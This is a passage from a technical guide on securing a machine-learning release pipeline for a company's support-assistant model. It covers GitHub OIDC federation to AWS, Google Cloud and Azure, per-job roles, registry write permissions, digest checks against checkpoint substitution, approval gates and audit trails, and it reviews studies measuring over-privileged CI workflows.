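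Suppose the training role can read `data/` and write to `candidates/`, and the job requests a session policy that allows only writes to `candidates/run-42/`. With the resulting credentials, the job can write to that folder but can't read `data/`, because the session policy doesn't include read access.

A session policy gives limited protection because the caller chooses it. Even if the training script requests a narrow session policy, a malicious package in the same job can make its own exchange without one. The policy helps only when someone steals the credentials but cannot request new ones, for example after finding them in a log. A limit that must always hold is better set in a permissions boundary, because the job cannot remove it.

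The formula also has an exception for storage. AWS keeps storage folders in containers called buckets. A bucket can have its own policy, and within one AWS account that policy can grant access that the role policy does not. The boundary and the session policy still limit a grant to the role, but not a grant to a particular session of the role (AWS, 2025). Larkfield therefore has to read the bucket's policy as well as the role's.

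### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure accept the same GitHub tokens but check them differently. On Google Cloud, an administrator writes the condition as an expression, such as `assertion.sub=='repo:larkfield/assistant:ref:refs/heads/main'`, which can also test other claims. The workflow then either receives permissions directly or takes on a service account, Google's nearest equivalent to an AWS role.

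On Azure, the administrator attaches a federated credential to an application or managed identity. A standard credential matches the token's issuer, audience and subject exactly. This rules out careless wildcards, but a team needs a separate credential for every branch or environment it uses. To require a particular reusable workflow, the team can have GitHub add `job_workflow_ref` to the subject. A more flexible type of credential, in preview, can check claims such as `repository_id`, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra*.

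Google Cloud and Azure pass grants down a hierarchy, so a role granted on a whole project or subscription applies to every storage bucket or account inside it. A Larkfield engineer who set a limit on one folder could undo it by granting a broad role higher up.

### Four roles for Larkfield

Larkfield now replaces its stored keys with four AWS roles. It also moves to the MLflow server hosted in SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, so that AWS can control access to the registry as well as to storage. Each registry operation on that server has its own AWS permission. The fragments below leave out minor permissions, such as listing a folder's contents.

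The training role reads the conversations and the base model, and writes checkpoints to a candidates area:

```json
[
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-ml/data/*",
                 "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-ml/base/*"] },
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-ml/candidates/*" }
]
```

A thief with this role could copy the customer conversations and replace any candidate with a poisoned checkpoint, but could not change the conversations or the registry, or forge a score. If the thief swapped the file before evaluation, Larkfield's jobs would test the poisoned checkpoint and, if it passed, register it. If the thief swapped it later, its digest would no longer match the one in the registry. The serving system has to compare the digests whenever it loads a model, because this role can overwrite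 even the checkpoint that customers are using.

The evaluation role reads candidates and writes scores:

```json
[
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-ml/candidates/*" },
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-ml/scores/*" }
]
```

A thief could do no more with it than with the old evaluation key: copy candidates and forge scores.

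The registration role creates versions:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["sagemaker-mlflow:GetModelVersion",
             "sagemaker-mlflow:CreateModelVersion"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sagemaker:eu-west-1:111122223333:mlflow-tracking-server/larkfield" }
```

A thief with this role could add a version that skipped evaluation and give it a false digest, but could not edit earlier versions or choose which one customers get. The new version would only point to a file, and Larkfield's serving system cannot read files outside the company's bucket, so the thief would also need the training role to plant an outside model.

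The promotion role moves the alias that decides which version is live:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["sagemaker-mlflow:GetModelVersion",
             "sagemaker-mlflow:SetRegisteredModelAlias"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sagemaker:eu-west-1:111122223333:mlflow-tracking-server/larkfield" }
```

Like the old promotion token, the promotion role would let a thief release any registered version, but not add a version or change a file. An attacker relying only on stolen roles would need three of the four to get their own model to customers: training to store the file, registration to list it and promotion to release it. It would be easier to poison a candidate and let Larkfield's own pipeline carry it forward, but this would work only if both the tests and the reviewer missed the poisoning.

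### Telling the jobs apart

Four roles give little protection if every job can take on all of them. Larkfield's training, evaluation and registration jobs belong to the same workflow and run from the main branch. Without environments, their tokens all have this subject:

`repo:larkfield@123456/assistant@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`

The other claims that AWS can check wouldn't distinguish the training job from the registration job either, so a malicious package in the training job could request a token and use it to assume the registration role.

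The simplest solution is to give each job its own environment. An environment does not have to have a reviewer, and its name is enough to change the subject. The training job becomes:

```yaml
  train:
    runs-on: [self-hosted, gpu-train]
    environment: train
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA  # v7
        with:
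          persist-credentials: false
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r train.txt
      - uses: aws-actions/configure-aws-credentials@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          role-to-assume: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/train
          aws-region: eu-west-1
      - run: python train.py
```

The token's subject now ends in `environment:train`, and the training role's trust policy requires that ending. Larkfield should also restrict each environment to the main branch. Otherwise an engineer could name the environment in a workflow on a private branch and assume the role without code review.

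Larkfield could instead keep one shared role and tell the jobs apart after the exchange. AWS keeps the subject available for later permission checks, so if each job had its own environment, a rule could allow registry writes only when the subject ends in `environment:register`. Most other GitHub claims, including `job_workflow_ref`, can be checked only in the trust policy. Separate roles are easier to review because each has one short list of permissions.

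### Trust policies that admit too much

Every GitHub customer's tokens come from the same issuer, so a valid signature proves only that some workflow on GitHub requested the token. The token's subject ties it to Larkfield. If the trust policy does not check the subject, anyone with a GitHub account can write a workflow that takes on the role.

*Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that several groups of researchers found such roles at real companies in 2023, but it does not give a count. No published scan seems to count faulty trust policies across AWS customers, and the policies are private, so it is hard to estimate how common the mistake is.

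AWS now refuses to create or update a GitHub role if its trust policy has no subject condition or only a wildcard for the subject. Akaike tried it in February 2026 and got an error, even though the new conditions were available. But AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* says the check does not apply to existing policies, so a role that Larkfield set up in 2022 and never edited could still be open to everyone. An administrator can close such gaps with a resource control policy, which sets a limit across all of an organisation's AWS accounts and can now also use the GitHub claims.

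A missing audience check is less serious. The job that requests a token also sets the token's audience, so the check does not keep out outsiders, who can request the right one. It is meant to stop a service that legitimately receives a token, such as a package registry, from passing it on to AWS. AWS also compares the audience with a list that the administrator entered when first connecting GitHub, which gives some protection if the trust policy omits the check.

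Administrators can create wildcards by accident. In the form described in AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the GitHub organisation is required but the repository and branch are optional, and AWS fills in a wildcard for each one left blank. An administrator at Larkfield who leaves both fields blank would create a role that any workflow in any of the company's repositories could assume. A pattern such as `repo:larkfield*` is worse because it also matches a stranger's organisation called `larkfield-tools`.

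A common compromise is to limit the role to one repository without restricting it further, as in `repo:larkfield/assistant:*`, and GitHub's AWS guide includes an example. Workflows from any branch, pull request or environment in the repository can then use the role. Terrateam, which sells software for managing cloud infrastructure, warns that someone could take on the role through a malicious pull request that adds or changes a workflow file. That person would normally need write access to the repository, since GitHub by default removes write permissions from runs that come from forks. At Larkfield, any engineer, or anyone who has stolen an engineer's password, could still use the role before a colleague had read the code. A wildcard in the subject does no harm if other conditions limit the role to a specific branch, environment or workflow.

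The last common mistake is making sessions longer than necessary. An AWS session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Larkfield's training run takes ten hours, so credentials issued at the start expire long before the script uploads the checkpoint. Raising the limit to 12 hours would solve this, but so would logging in again just before the upload, which keeps each session short.

The role's maximum session length matters more than the length a job requests, because the caller can choose any length up to the maximum. Malicious code in a training job could request new credentials in the job's final minute and use them after the job ends. A ten-hour job therefore gives an attacker up to 11 hours of access if the maximum is one hour, and up to 22 if it is 12 hours. AWS does not allow a role's maximum to be less than one hour, so even if a promotion job requests only 15 minutes, an attacker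 in that job can request 60.

### Names that change hands

Until 2026 the default subject contained only names, such as `repo:larkfield/assistant`. If Larkfield renamed its organisation, a stranger could register the old name, create a repository called `assistant` and obtain tokens with the old subject. Any cloud role that still trusted that subject would accept those tokens.

GitHub (2026) added the permanent IDs to prevent this. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 have them automatically. Other repositories keep the names-only format until an administrator opts in, which Larkfield has done.

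The first version of the fix was flawed because it joined the name and the ID with a hyphen, which organisation names can also contain. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes how an attacker could have registered an organisation whose plain name matched a future victim's combined name and ID, then waited for the victim to opt in. GitHub withdrew its announcement after six hours and disabled the feature after the researcher reported the problem. The current format uses @, which GitHub does not allow in names.

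Changing the subject format can break a deployment, because the cloud provider compares the whole subject. An administrator can look up the new subject on GitHub before switching. On AWS, the trust policy can list both versions during the change. On Azure, Microsoft advises adding a second credential, testing it and then deleting the old one. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* tells the ministry's teams to review their Azure deployments before turning on the new format widely. Renaming a repository switches it to the new format automatically, so its cloud access may stop unexpectedly.

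The other change of 2026 concerns custom properties, which are labels that an organisation attaches to its repositories. GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* (2026) announced in March that administrators could include these labels in identity tokens. GitHub suggests labels for the owning team or the compliance tier. Larkfield could label the repositories that may use customer conversations and write one trust policy for all of them. It would not have to edit the policy for each new repository, but anyone who can change a label could then grant cloud access. On AWS, trust policies can check only certain GitHub claims, and custom properties are not among them. Larkfield would have to add the label to the token's subject, which changes the subject's whole format, and update its trust policies to match.

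### Why the job is the boundary

As with GITHUB_TOKEN, Larkfield cannot limit the identity token to one step. GitHub puts the address and password for requesting a token in the runner's environment variables, where every step can read them. In the training job above, a malicious package could therefore request a token and take on the training role during installation, before the login step runs.

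The AWS login action puts the temporary credentials into environment variables so that later steps can use them. GitHub's sample workflow relies on this to upload a file in the step after the login. The action can instead return the credentials as an output for one chosen step. This prevents other steps from using them by mistake, but those steps can still request their own credentials.

The practical rule is to grant `id-token: write` job by job and to assume that any code in the job can use the role. Linters and formatting checks belong in a job without that permission. Larkfield's training job has to run a lot of outside code, so its role gives no access beyond the candidates area. The promotion job runs very little outside code. It cannot request a production token until a reviewer approves it, because it does not start before then.

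Like GITHUB_TOKEN, short-lived cloud credentials can still be misused by an attacker while the job is running. In May 2026 attackers took identity tokens from a runner's memory. If Larkfield notices a theft during the session, an administrator can attach an explicit deny to the role for all sessions that began before a given time. For roles used on its own GPU servers, the company can also deny requests from outside its network. Stolen credentials would then fail elsewhere, but malicious code on the server could still use them.

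## Registry writes, approvals and logs: what registry software allows

Larkfield's four roles work only because its registry has a separate permission for each kind of write. In many registries, a single "write" permission covers uploading a model file, creating the version that points to it, overwriting or deleting a version, editing its metadata and test scores, moving the alias or approval status, and deploying.

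### How finely each registry divides write access

On the open-source, self-hosted MLflow server, creating a model version, tagging one and moving an alias all require the same edit permission, and only deletion requires a higher one, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. The separate registration and promotion tokens in Larkfield's earlier workflow could therefore both have promoted a model on such a server. MLflow also leaves access control off until an administrator starts the server with the login option, and the first administrator account has a default password published in the documentation.

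Whoever creates a model in MLflow automatically gets full control over it, including the right to delete its versions and give other people access. A person should therefore create the support assistant's registry entry, so that the pipeline's account doesn't get this control.

Since version 3.17, MLflow administrators have been able to grant access to model versions separately from the model that contains them, as *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes. Larkfield could give an account read access to the model and edit access to its versions, but the edit grant would cover the versions of every model the account can read. On a default server, every account can read every model. To limit the grant to particular models, an administrator has to change the default to no access and then allow reading model by model. MLflow does not state whether moving an alias counts as editing the model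 or editing a version, so a team should test this with the real account before relying on the split.

| Registry | Create a version | Edit its tags | Choose the live version | Delete a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow on a company's own server | Edit permission | Edit permission | Edit permission | Manage permission |
| AWS-hosted MLflow | `CreateModelVersion` | `SetModelVersionTag` | `SetRegisteredModelAlias` | `DeleteModelVersion` |
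| Databricks Unity Catalog | `CREATE MODEL VERSION` | `APPLY TAG` | Ownership of the model | Ownership of the model |
| SageMaker's own registry | `CreateModelPackage` | `UpdateModelPackage` | `UpdateModelPackage`, with optional limits on stage and status | `DeleteModelPackage` |

Larkfield uses AWS-hosted MLflow, which has the most fine-grained permissions in the table. But AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker with MLflow* shows that these permissions apply to a whole MLflow server, not to individual models. If Larkfield kept a fraud-detection model on the same server, the support assistant's promotion role could move that model's alias too, so a model that needs separate protection has to be on its own server.

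Unity Catalog, from the data company Databricks, stores models alongside tables. Its permission to create a model version does not allow the holder to run, modify or tag one, according to Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference*. Promotion is harder to grant on its own, because whoever moves an alias must own the model or administer the whole catalogue, according to Databricks' *Model Alias*. Databricks' *model-versions command group* explains that owners can also delete versions, so Larkfield could not reproduce its narrow promotion role in Unity Catalog.

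SageMaker also has its own registry, separate from MLflow, in which each version has an approval status. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* gives sample policies under which a data scientist can approve a model for development, a quality assurance specialist can approve or reject it in testing, and only a lead engineer can approve it for production. The samples need correcting before use, because the testing stage is "QA" in the explanation but "Staging" in the code, and some of the code lacks commas.

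The samples also restrict only the stage and the status. According to AWS, the same update call can change a version's metadata and its inference specification, which contains the path to the model files. A tester who is allowed to mark a version as approved may therefore also be able to point it at a different file.

Some registries hardly divide write access. Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions* describes one in which a single grant lets a user register, edit, deploy and delete models. The Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models, keeps each model in a Git repository. Anyone with write access to the repository can replace the weights and edit the scores on the model's description page, so a team that loads models from the Hub should request an exact commit.

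Google's Vertex AI has separate permissions for uploading a model, updating its record, deleting it and deploying it. Azure Machine Learning has one permission for both creating and editing a model record, and separate permissions for deletion and deployment. Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments, assigns roles to people and lets registry administrators protect an alias so that ordinary members cannot move it. Permission lists change often, so Larkfield should log in as each role and try the operations that role should not be able to perform.

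### Changing the file behind the entry

A registry entry usually contains a path to files in a storage bucket, not the files themselves. Anyone who can write to that path can change the model without changing the registry entry. The version number, tags, approval and alias all stay the same, and the next server that starts will load the new weights.

Registries do little to reveal this. SageMaker's registry has an optional field for the storage service's fingerprint of the model file. Unity Catalog's version record includes the storage location, the run that produced the model and the people who created and last updated it, but no digest. An attacker may also be able to look up the file's path. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-2734* describes a flaw in MLflow up to version 3.9.0 that let any logged-in user list every model version on the server, including the location of its files.

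The serving system is the last place to catch a substituted model, and it often has no check either. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes administrators can require a container image to have a valid signature before it starts, but this doesn't cover a model stored in a bucket. A helper program called the storage initializer downloads the model after the signature checks have finished, and the server loads whatever the bucket returned.

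Larkfield can prevent the overwriting. Amazon's storage service can refuse a write to any path that already holds a file, and an administrator can require this in the bucket's policy. The training role could then add new candidates but not replace old ones. Keeping old copies of overwritten files gives less protection, because a server that requests the path without specifying a version still receives the newest copy. Anyone who can edit the bucket's policy can remove these limits, so no pipeline role should have that permission.

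The digest is a second defence against substitution, wherever it took place. Since a checkpoint is a folder of files, Larkfield computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and then computes a digest of the manifest. The manifest has to include the small files too, because an attacker who altered only the tokenizer would change the model's input without touching its weights.

Kliukovkin proposed a check of this kind for KServe. An operator would declare the expected digest in the service's settings, and the storage initializer would refuse to start the server if the download did not match. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared. In tests on a single machine with a 140-gigabyte model, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Computing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read the file from disk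 again. For a 14-gigabyte model, close to the size of Larkfield's, rereading the file added 7%, or about 13 seconds.

The check has to block the server on every error, including a missing digest. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the place where the digest is kept could delete it to bypass the check. Blocking on every error lets someone who can damage the file stop new servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the right trade-off. The check also happens only once, so a malicious program running beside the model server could alter the file afterwards. If the model server alone restarts, it reuses the file without a new check.

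Alternatively, a team can package the model as a container image and request it by digest, so the address identifies the contents. KServe can now load these images directly. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first load of a 140-gigabyte model took about twice as long as a plain download. Further copies on the same machine started in 12 seconds instead of 41 minutes, because the machine had kept the image. A company that often starts extra copies on the same machines would therefore gain speed as well as security.

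With either method, anyone who can edit the serving settings can change the expected digest, so Larkfield should guard those settings as carefully as the alias.

### Making a bad model look tested

Suppose a thief has Larkfield's training role and wants customers to receive a checkpoint that would fail its tests. If the bucket allows overwriting, the thief can let the training job write an untampered checkpoint, wait until the evaluation job has passed it, and then replace it. The score report will still be genuine, but it will describe the overwritten file.

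Larkfield blocks this by carrying one digest from the test to the serving system. The evaluation job downloads the checkpoint to its own disk, then hashes and tests that copy. If it instead hashed the bucket's copy after the test, the thief could swap the file before it was hashed. The registration job then stores the digest it receives from the evaluation job. It must not compute a new one, because if the file had been swapped, it would record the planted file's digest and every later check would pass.

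MLflow accepts tags when a job registers a version, so the registration role can store the digest without permission to edit tags later. None of Larkfield's roles has that permission. On an ordinary MLflow server, anyone who can create a version can also rewrite the digest of an old one.

An attacker could instead leave the model file unchanged and record false test scores. In many teams the training script records its own test results, so a malicious package in the training job can report any accuracy the attacker chooses. MLflow's permissions do not prevent this, because a training job needs edit access to its experiment to record anything, and that access also lets it record test scores.

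At Larkfield only the evaluation role can write to the scores folder. It names each report after the digest of the checkpoint it tested, and includes the digest of the test questions and the commit of the evaluation script. The promotion job, which now has read access to that folder, takes the digest from the registry and looks for the matching report:

```python
client = MlflowClient()
new = client.get_model_version("support-assistant", VERSION)
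digest = new.tags["digest"]
report = read_report(f"scores/{digest}.json")   # Larkfield's own function

if report["digest"] != digest or report["passed"] is not True:
    raise SystemExit("No passing report for this checkpoint")

client.set_registered_model_alias("support-assistant", "champion", VERSION)
```

A thief with the training and registration roles could register a planted file under the digest of a checkpoint that had passed. The script would find a genuine report and move the alias, but the serving system would reject the file because its digest doesn't match the registered one. A thief with the promotion role could skip the script and move the alias directly, so the serving system also checks for a passing report. It also checks a block list of withdrawn models, which no pipeline role can edit, so a stolen promotion role can no longer be used to bring back a model that Larkfield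 withdrew for bad behaviour.

These measures fail if the thief controls the evaluation job, and the checkpoint itself can be the way in. Some model formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Cesarano and Monperrus mention about a hundred models on Hugging Face, which researchers disclosed in February 2024, with malicious code of this kind. Larkfield accepts only safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no code. (A backdoored model can still pass an evaluation that nobody has tampered with.)

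Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* warns of a related problem. A deployment job tests and releases each new model version automatically, and by default it runs with the credentials of the model's owner. Someone who is only allowed to create versions can therefore run code as the owner and promote a version by moving an alias to it. Databricks recommends running the job under a separate account with minimal permissions.

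### The approval gate

Automated checks can confirm that a file passed its tests, but Larkfield wants a person to decide whether customers should get it. That person makes the decision in GitHub's `production` environment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve.

GitHub can also stop the person who started a run from approving it. Larkfield turns this on, but it is weaker than a true two-person rule. The person who started the run is usually the one who merged the change, so an engineer could write a change, ask a colleague to merge it and then approve its release.

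By default, repository administrators can bypass the environment's rules, including the one that limits it to the main branch. Larkfield switches this off, but an administrator could switch it on again, so the security team gets an alert whenever the environment's settings change. GitHub offers required reviewers on private repositories only with its Enterprise plan. A company on a cheaper plan would have to require approval somewhere else, such as in the registry.

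Databricks has an experimental approval feature for deployment jobs. The job evaluates a new model version, then fails by design because the version lacks an approval tag. When a reviewer clicks "Approve", Databricks adds the tag and resumes the job. Anyone with `APPLY TAG` could also add the tag by hand. An administrator can prevent this by making it a governed tag, which, according to Microsoft, also requires permission on the tag itself. Databricks suggests separate tags for the legal and security teams, and a policy that stops the model's owner from approving.

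The approval tag stays on the version after release. If a company withdrew the model but left the tag on, anyone who could run the deployment job could release it again without a new approval. The owner can also move an alias without running the job, so the feature protects only one of the ways to promote a model.

In SageMaker's registry, changing a version's status to approved can start a deployment. Rejecting the version in use can also start one, because the pipeline then deploys the latest version that is still approved, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. An engineer who rejects a faulty model could therefore release a version that nobody meant to use. A pipeline step can also set the status, so a version may be marked "Approved" without anyone having reviewed it.

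### What a reviewer needs to see

GitHub's approval screen shows which job is waiting and for which environment. A reviewer cannot judge a model from that, or from the code change alone, since one edited line may accompany thousands of new customer conversations. Larkfield's evaluation job therefore writes a summary that the reviewer can open from the run. (A malicious package in the training job could falsify a summary written there.) It contains:

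- the version in use and the candidate's digest
- the scores of both models on the same questions, with every question that the candidate newly gets wrong
- sample answers from both models on sensitive subjects, such as refunds and account closures
- changes since the last release to the code, packages, training data, base model and test questions

The list of new mistakes is more useful than the total score. Suppose version 41 answered 930 of 1,000 questions correctly and version 42 answered 934. Version 42 may have corrected 24 of the earlier mistakes and made 20 new ones, and all 20 may concern refunds.

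A common objection to approvals is that reviewers stop reading requests they see again and again. This is plausible, but no published study seems to measure how often reviewers reject model releases or how carefully they check them. The risk must depend partly on volume. Larkfield releases a model about every three weeks, or about 17 approvals a year. A company that retrains 20 models every night would need 20 approvals a day, and few of those requests would get much attention.

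Microsoft repeats Databricks' advice to automate deployment where possible, and to send a request to an outside CI/CD system when human approval is required. A company with many models could require a reviewer only when the training code, packages, base model or test questions have changed, or when scores move outside a set range. But an attacker who can keep a poisoned checkpoint within those limits would avoid review. Larkfield has few enough releases to review them all.

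An organisation can also check whether its reviewers are paying attention by having the platform team occasionally submit a candidate with an obvious fault, such as an evaluation that covered only half the questions, and seeing whether anyone rejects it. It can also check the time between request and approval, because a reviewer who approves within ten seconds cannot have read the summary.

### The audit trail

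An alias shows which version is live now, but not who moved it or where it pointed before. No single system at Larkfield holds the whole history. GitHub has the commit and the approver, AWS has a log of who used each role, and MLflow has the version. The promotion job therefore gathers the important facts into one record:

```json
{
  "model": "support-assistant",
  "alias": "champion",
  "old_version": 41,
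  "new_version": 42,
  "old_digest": "sha256:7be1...",
  "new_digest": "sha256:c04d...",
  "actor": "rhollis",
  "approver": "tmarsh",
  "approval_requested": "2026-11-17T14:07:02Z",
  "approved": "2026-11-17T14:07:11Z",
  "recorded": "2026-11-17T14:08:40Z",
  "workflow_run": 19844012377,
  "commit": "9f2c..."
}
```

The job needs `actions: read` to get the approver's name from the run's review history on GitHub. It writes the record before it moves the alias, and stops if the write fails, because an unrecorded promotion could hide an attack. If the record is written but the promotion then fails, the leftover record does little harm.

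Larkfield keeps these records in a separate AWS account that belongs to its security team, because someone who stole the pipeline's credentials could rewrite any log the pipeline can edit. The promotion role can add records there but cannot read, replace or delete them. A retention lock on the storage prevents even that account's administrators from deleting records for two years. GitHub deletes workflow logs after 90 days by default, so Larkfield also copies the logs of every promotion run there.

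A thief with the promotion role could still move the alias without writing a record, or write a false one, so a small program in the security account compares the alias with the newest record every five minutes. AWS separately logs each exchange of a GitHub token for a role, including the token's subject, and the security team can compare that log with the workflow run in the record. A company that uses SageMaker's own registry can also get a notification whenever a model changes stage, according to AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle*.

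### Tracing version 42 to its source

On 2 December, a customer complains that the assistant promised a refund that Larkfield does not offer. The conversation took place on 24 November. An engineer traces the model behind it in five steps:

1. The serving system logs the digest of every model it loads. On 24 November, the server that handled the conversation was running `c04d...`.
2. The audit log links that digest to version 42, which replaced version 41 on 17 November. It also gives the workflow run, the commit and the approver.
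3. The registry entry for version 42 has the same digest. The engineer downloads the checkpoint, computes its digest again and gets a match, so customers received the file that Larkfield had tested.
4. The score report with that digest in its name lists 20 refund questions that version 41 answered correctly and version 42 did not. The summary had shown them to the reviewer, who approved the release nine seconds after the request.
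5. The commit shows a routine change to the learning rate. A file beside the checkpoint lists the digests of the training data and the base model. The data include conversations from a one-week promotion during which staff really did offer such refunds.

The cause was an ordinary mistake in choosing the data, followed by a careless approval. The engineer can be fairly sure of the path from the customer's conversation back to the test, because anyone can recompute the digest it relies on. The link from the checkpoint to its training data is weaker, because it depends on a file that the training job wrote about itself. Cesarano and Monperrus find the same weakness in AI software more widely, which records only part of a model's lineage.

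Larkfield adds version 42's digest to the block list and uses the same promotion workflow to move the alias back to version 41. The reviewer can approve this quickly because version 41 has already served customers and its digest has not changed.

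## Measurements of access in real workflows

Few of the projects researchers have examined divide their permissions as finely as Larkfield does. The proportion is hard to estimate because each study defines over-privilege differently and nearly all are limited to public workflow files.

### The 99.8% figure from 2021

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories and judged 99.8% of the workflows over-privileged. Only about 900 workflow files had a `permissions` field, and 62% of those limited the token to reading. The researchers assumed that every other workflow ran on GitHub's default, which at the time let the token write to the repository.

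The data end in July 2021, the year GitHub introduced the `permissions` field, so engineers had had little time to adopt it. The figure also doesn't show how many workflows could have done without write access. The researchers found repositories by searching for events created by GitHub's automation account, which favours workflows that change something. Many of those workflows must have needed some write access, though probably not to everything. A workflow file doesn't show whether the repository's owner has chosen a stricter default.

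GitHub introduced a read-only default in 2023, so the figure is out of date for new organisations. In June of that year, GitHub acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they did not need, but it did not give a count.

Koishybayev and colleagues also measured access to secrets, which is more directly relevant to model registries. About half the repositories passed at least one secret to a workflow, and workflows passed secrets directly to some 4,500 outside actions. About 5,700 actions could read secrets they had not been given, because the runner stored a job's secrets in files that every step could open. GitHub replied that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict the access later. The researchers also found at least 565 public repositories that used self-hosted runners, and in 292 of them a pull request could start a job on the owner's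 machine.

### What counts as over-privileged

A more recent survey gives a much lower figure, mainly because it counts something else. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) studied 500 workflows from the most-starred repositories on GitHub and classed 46.3% of the 12,915 jobs in them as over-privileged.

They looked up the permissions that each action needs in a public list from StepSecurity, a company that sells workflow security tools. They called a job over-privileged if at least one of its actions needed fewer permissions than all its actions combined. For example, a job might download the code, which requires `contents: read`, and then run a style checker that comments on pull requests, which requires `pull-requests: write`. GitHub gives both permissions to both steps, so the job is over-privileged even if its author granted only the permissions the job needs.

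The survey therefore measures a limit of GitHub's design more than carelessness. A single-step job could have write access to the whole repository and still not be counted.

The first version of the paper, which had almost the same total, breaks the figure down. Of 12,916 jobs, 6,212 had at least two actions whose permissions were known from StepSecurity's list, and 97% of those jobs were over-privileged. The other jobs had at most one such action, so they could not count as over-privileged whatever else they ran. The overall percentage therefore depends mostly on how many jobs combine two or more listed actions.

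The researchers also ran 39 jobs, chosen from those the survey had already classed as over-privileged, and recorded which permissions each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step left part of the job's access unused. Because of how the jobs were chosen, this 97% rate can't be generalised to all jobs. The number fell from 38 to 14 when the researchers ignored three permissions that only read data anyone can see in a public repository.

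| Result | What it counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | Workflows without a `permissions` field | 447,238 public workflows, up to July 2021 |
| 46.3% | Jobs in which some action needs less than the others combined | 12,915 jobs in popular public repositories |
| 38 of 39 | Jobs in which some step left a permission unused during a run | Jobs already classed as over-privileged |
| 14 of 39 | The same, ignoring reads of public data | The same 39 jobs |

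The definitions can classify the same job differently. For example, a job might have only `contents: read`, download the code with GitHub's checkout action and then run three scripts. Koishybayev and colleagues would have counted it among the few good jobs. It would not be over-privileged under the Granite survey's definition, because checkout is its only listed action. It would be over-privileged in the test runs, because the scripts never use the permission, but not if public reads were ignored.

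Larkfield's evaluation job looked like this before the company moved to cloud roles. In a private repository, however, a malicious package could use a token with read access to copy every branch of the code, so the lower count of 14 applies only to public projects.

Neither the two surveys nor broader counts of security problems show how many jobs today have write access that none of their steps need. Benedetti and colleagues found 24,905 issues in the workflows of 646 repositories that 50 open-source projects depended on, but only one of their seven checks concerned permissions. Such totals also vary with the scanner. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares several scanners on the same 2,722 workflows and finds large differences in the kinds and number of weaknesses they report.

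### How Granite limits each step

Engineers usually get round GitHub's job-wide permissions by splitting the job. Granite, the system that Moazen and colleagues built, keeps the job whole and controls what each step can do with the token:

1. When a job arrives, Granite's modified runner removes the real GITHUB_TOKEN from the places where steps could read it. A separate program, the broker, keeps the token.
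2. Each step receives a stand-in token, which GitHub itself does not accept.
3. When a step contacts GitHub, the request goes through the broker. The broker identifies the step and works out which permission the request needs.
4. If the step's policy includes that permission, the broker attaches the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses the request and logs it.

The workflow file does not have to change. The broker also handles requests that bypass GitHub's main API, such as pushing a commit with git or uploading a container image.

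To create the policies, a team first runs its workflows in observation mode, in which Granite records the permissions each step uses. A developer reviews the result and then turns on enforcement. Each policy applies to a step in a particular workflow, because the same action can need different permissions in different workflows. For example, one popular action that lists changed files needs permission to read pull requests when a pull request starts the workflow, but needs no permission when a push starts it.

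The researchers tested Granite on ten jobs from eight popular projects, which they copied into a private organisation. In each job, they altered one action so that it misused a permission it did not need. In a copy of AutoGPT, an open-source framework for AI agents, the altered action could replace one of the project's dependencies. All ten attacks worked on GitHub's standard runner, but Granite blocked them all, including seven that also tried to bypass its controls.

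The Granite study counted the steps that could write to the repository in 42 over-privileged jobs. On average, six steps in a job had write access but only one needed it, so Granite removed write access from about 83.3% of the steps that had it. In three jobs from TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, ten steps had write access but only three needed it.

In trials covering 46 repositories and 127 different actions, every job that worked on the standard runner also worked with Granite, except one that Granite blocks by design. Enforcement made steps 7.9% slower on average, and observation mode made them 16.5% slower. Most of the enforcement delay came from relaying network traffic. The speed tests used common software-development actions, so they don't show how much Granite would slow a job that moves a 16-gigabyte checkpoint.

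### What Granite would change at Larkfield

Granite needs a modified runner, and GitHub does not let customers modify the machines it hosts. Larkfield could use Granite for the training and evaluation jobs on its own GPU servers, but not for registration or promotion, which run on machines hosted by GitHub. Granite also requires each runner to take only one job, and Larkfield already sets its runners up this way.

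A policy based on observed runs can be too narrow. If a step needs an extra permission only after a failed upload, and no upload failed during observation, Granite will refuse the request the first time an upload fails. The job may fail, but the repository stays safe and the log shows which permission was missing. The policy can also be too broad. If an action was already malicious during observation, the policy would treat its misuse as a need, and the developer reviewing the policy would have to notice.

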